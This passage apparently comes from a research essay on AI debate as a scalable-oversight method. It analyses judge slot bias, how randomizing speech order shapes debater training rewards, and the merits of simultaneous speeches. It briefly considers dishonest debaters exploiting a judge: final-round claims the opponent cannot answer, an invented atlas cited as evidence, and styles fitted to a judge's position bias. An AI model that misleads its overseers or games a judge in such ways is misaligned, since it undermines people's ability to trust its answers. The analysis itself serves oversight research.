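1/(1 + e^(−7(*C*₀ − *C*₁))).

This formula isn't linear in the reward, so the way the experimenter randomizes the order matters. Suppose the judge has a slot bias of 0.9 and Rome's debater writes two speeches, one that brings merit and content bias to 0.5 and a weaker one that brings them to 0.1:

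| Slot when judging the better speech | Slot when judging the weaker speech | Judge's confidence in Rome | Target for preferring the better speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0.80 and 0.73 | 62% |
| Second | Second | 0.40 and 0.31 | 65% |
| First | Second | 0.80 and 0.31 | 97% |
| Second | First | 0.40 and 0.73 | 9% |

Averaging the confidence over both orders first would give a target of 64%. If each transcript gets its own coin toss, the target averages only 58%, and a quarter of the time it strongly favours the weaker speech. If both transcripts share one toss, the target is always close to 64%. Sharing the toss requires no extra judge calls, so it is the better choice for training debaters this way.

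In theory, using the judge's log-odds as the reward would work even better with a shared toss, because an additive slot bias then cancels exactly. The two speeches differ by 0.4 in log-odds in either slot. Arnesen and colleagues tried log-odds as a reward for other reasons, and the resulting model won only 42% of its debates against the one trained on plain confidence, so removing slot bias is not the only consideration when choosing a reward.

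Training worked with random order. The fully trained debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. These results don't show whether the debaters adapted to their slots. In a published example, the debaters call each other "Debater A" and "Debater B". If those letters match the order on the page, a debater could learn one style for A and another for B. Leaving the letters out of the debaters' instructions, as Khan's team did, prevents this.

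To compare trained models, Arnesen and colleagues had them debate each question twice, swapping answers for the second debate. A model won if the judge's average confidence in it was above 50%. If a separate coin toss sets the order in each debate, a model gets the same slot in the order both times on half the questions, and a judge that favors one slot can decide a close match on that basis. Giving each model each slot once would avoid this.

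### Letting both sides write at once

Kovařík and Carey mention simultaneous speeches as an alternative to randomizing the order. In a three-round sequential debate, the second debater can answer all three of its opponent's speeches, while the first can answer only two. If both write their speeches at the same time in each round, each can answer two. This removes the extra reply from every debate, whereas randomizing the order gives it to each side in half of them.

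Simultaneous debate is a better remedy when a single verdict matters, because neither debater depends on a favourable coin toss. The experimenter can also swap the speeches in the transcript to deal with the judge's remaining preference for one position on the page. The page order still needs to be random or balanced, because the judge has to read one speech before the other.

But simultaneous speeches don't make a debate truthful. In the example with two pairs of facts, suppose each debater has to choose a fact without knowing the other's choice. The debater arguing for a high value wants to complete a pair, and its opponent wants to avoid that, so both do best by choosing at random. They complete a pair a quarter of the time, and the judge's belief averages 0.45. That is further from the correct answer of 0.8 than the 0.5 obtained by averaging the two sequential games.

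Each debater can also make claims in the final round that the other has no chance to answer. A dishonest debater may still gain more from this than an honest one. Liu and colleagues limited the problem in their debates by forbidding new evidence in the rebuttals. Under that rule, a debater who wanted to cite an invented atlas would have to do so earlier, while its opponent could still challenge it.

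The other possible drawback is weaker refutation, because debaters can't respond to what their opponent says in the same round. Current evidence suggests this drawback is small. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were as accurate after one round, when no rebuttal was possible, as after two. When the two sides never saw each other's arguments but the judge read both, accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues likewise found no significant effect from cutting three rounds to one.

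These results may depend more on the debaters than on the format. If judges gain almost nothing from today's rebuttals, delaying a rebuttal by one round can do little harm. If debaters learn to expose subtle errors, each rebuttal would help judges more, and simultaneous debates might then need an extra round so that each side could answer the other's important claims.
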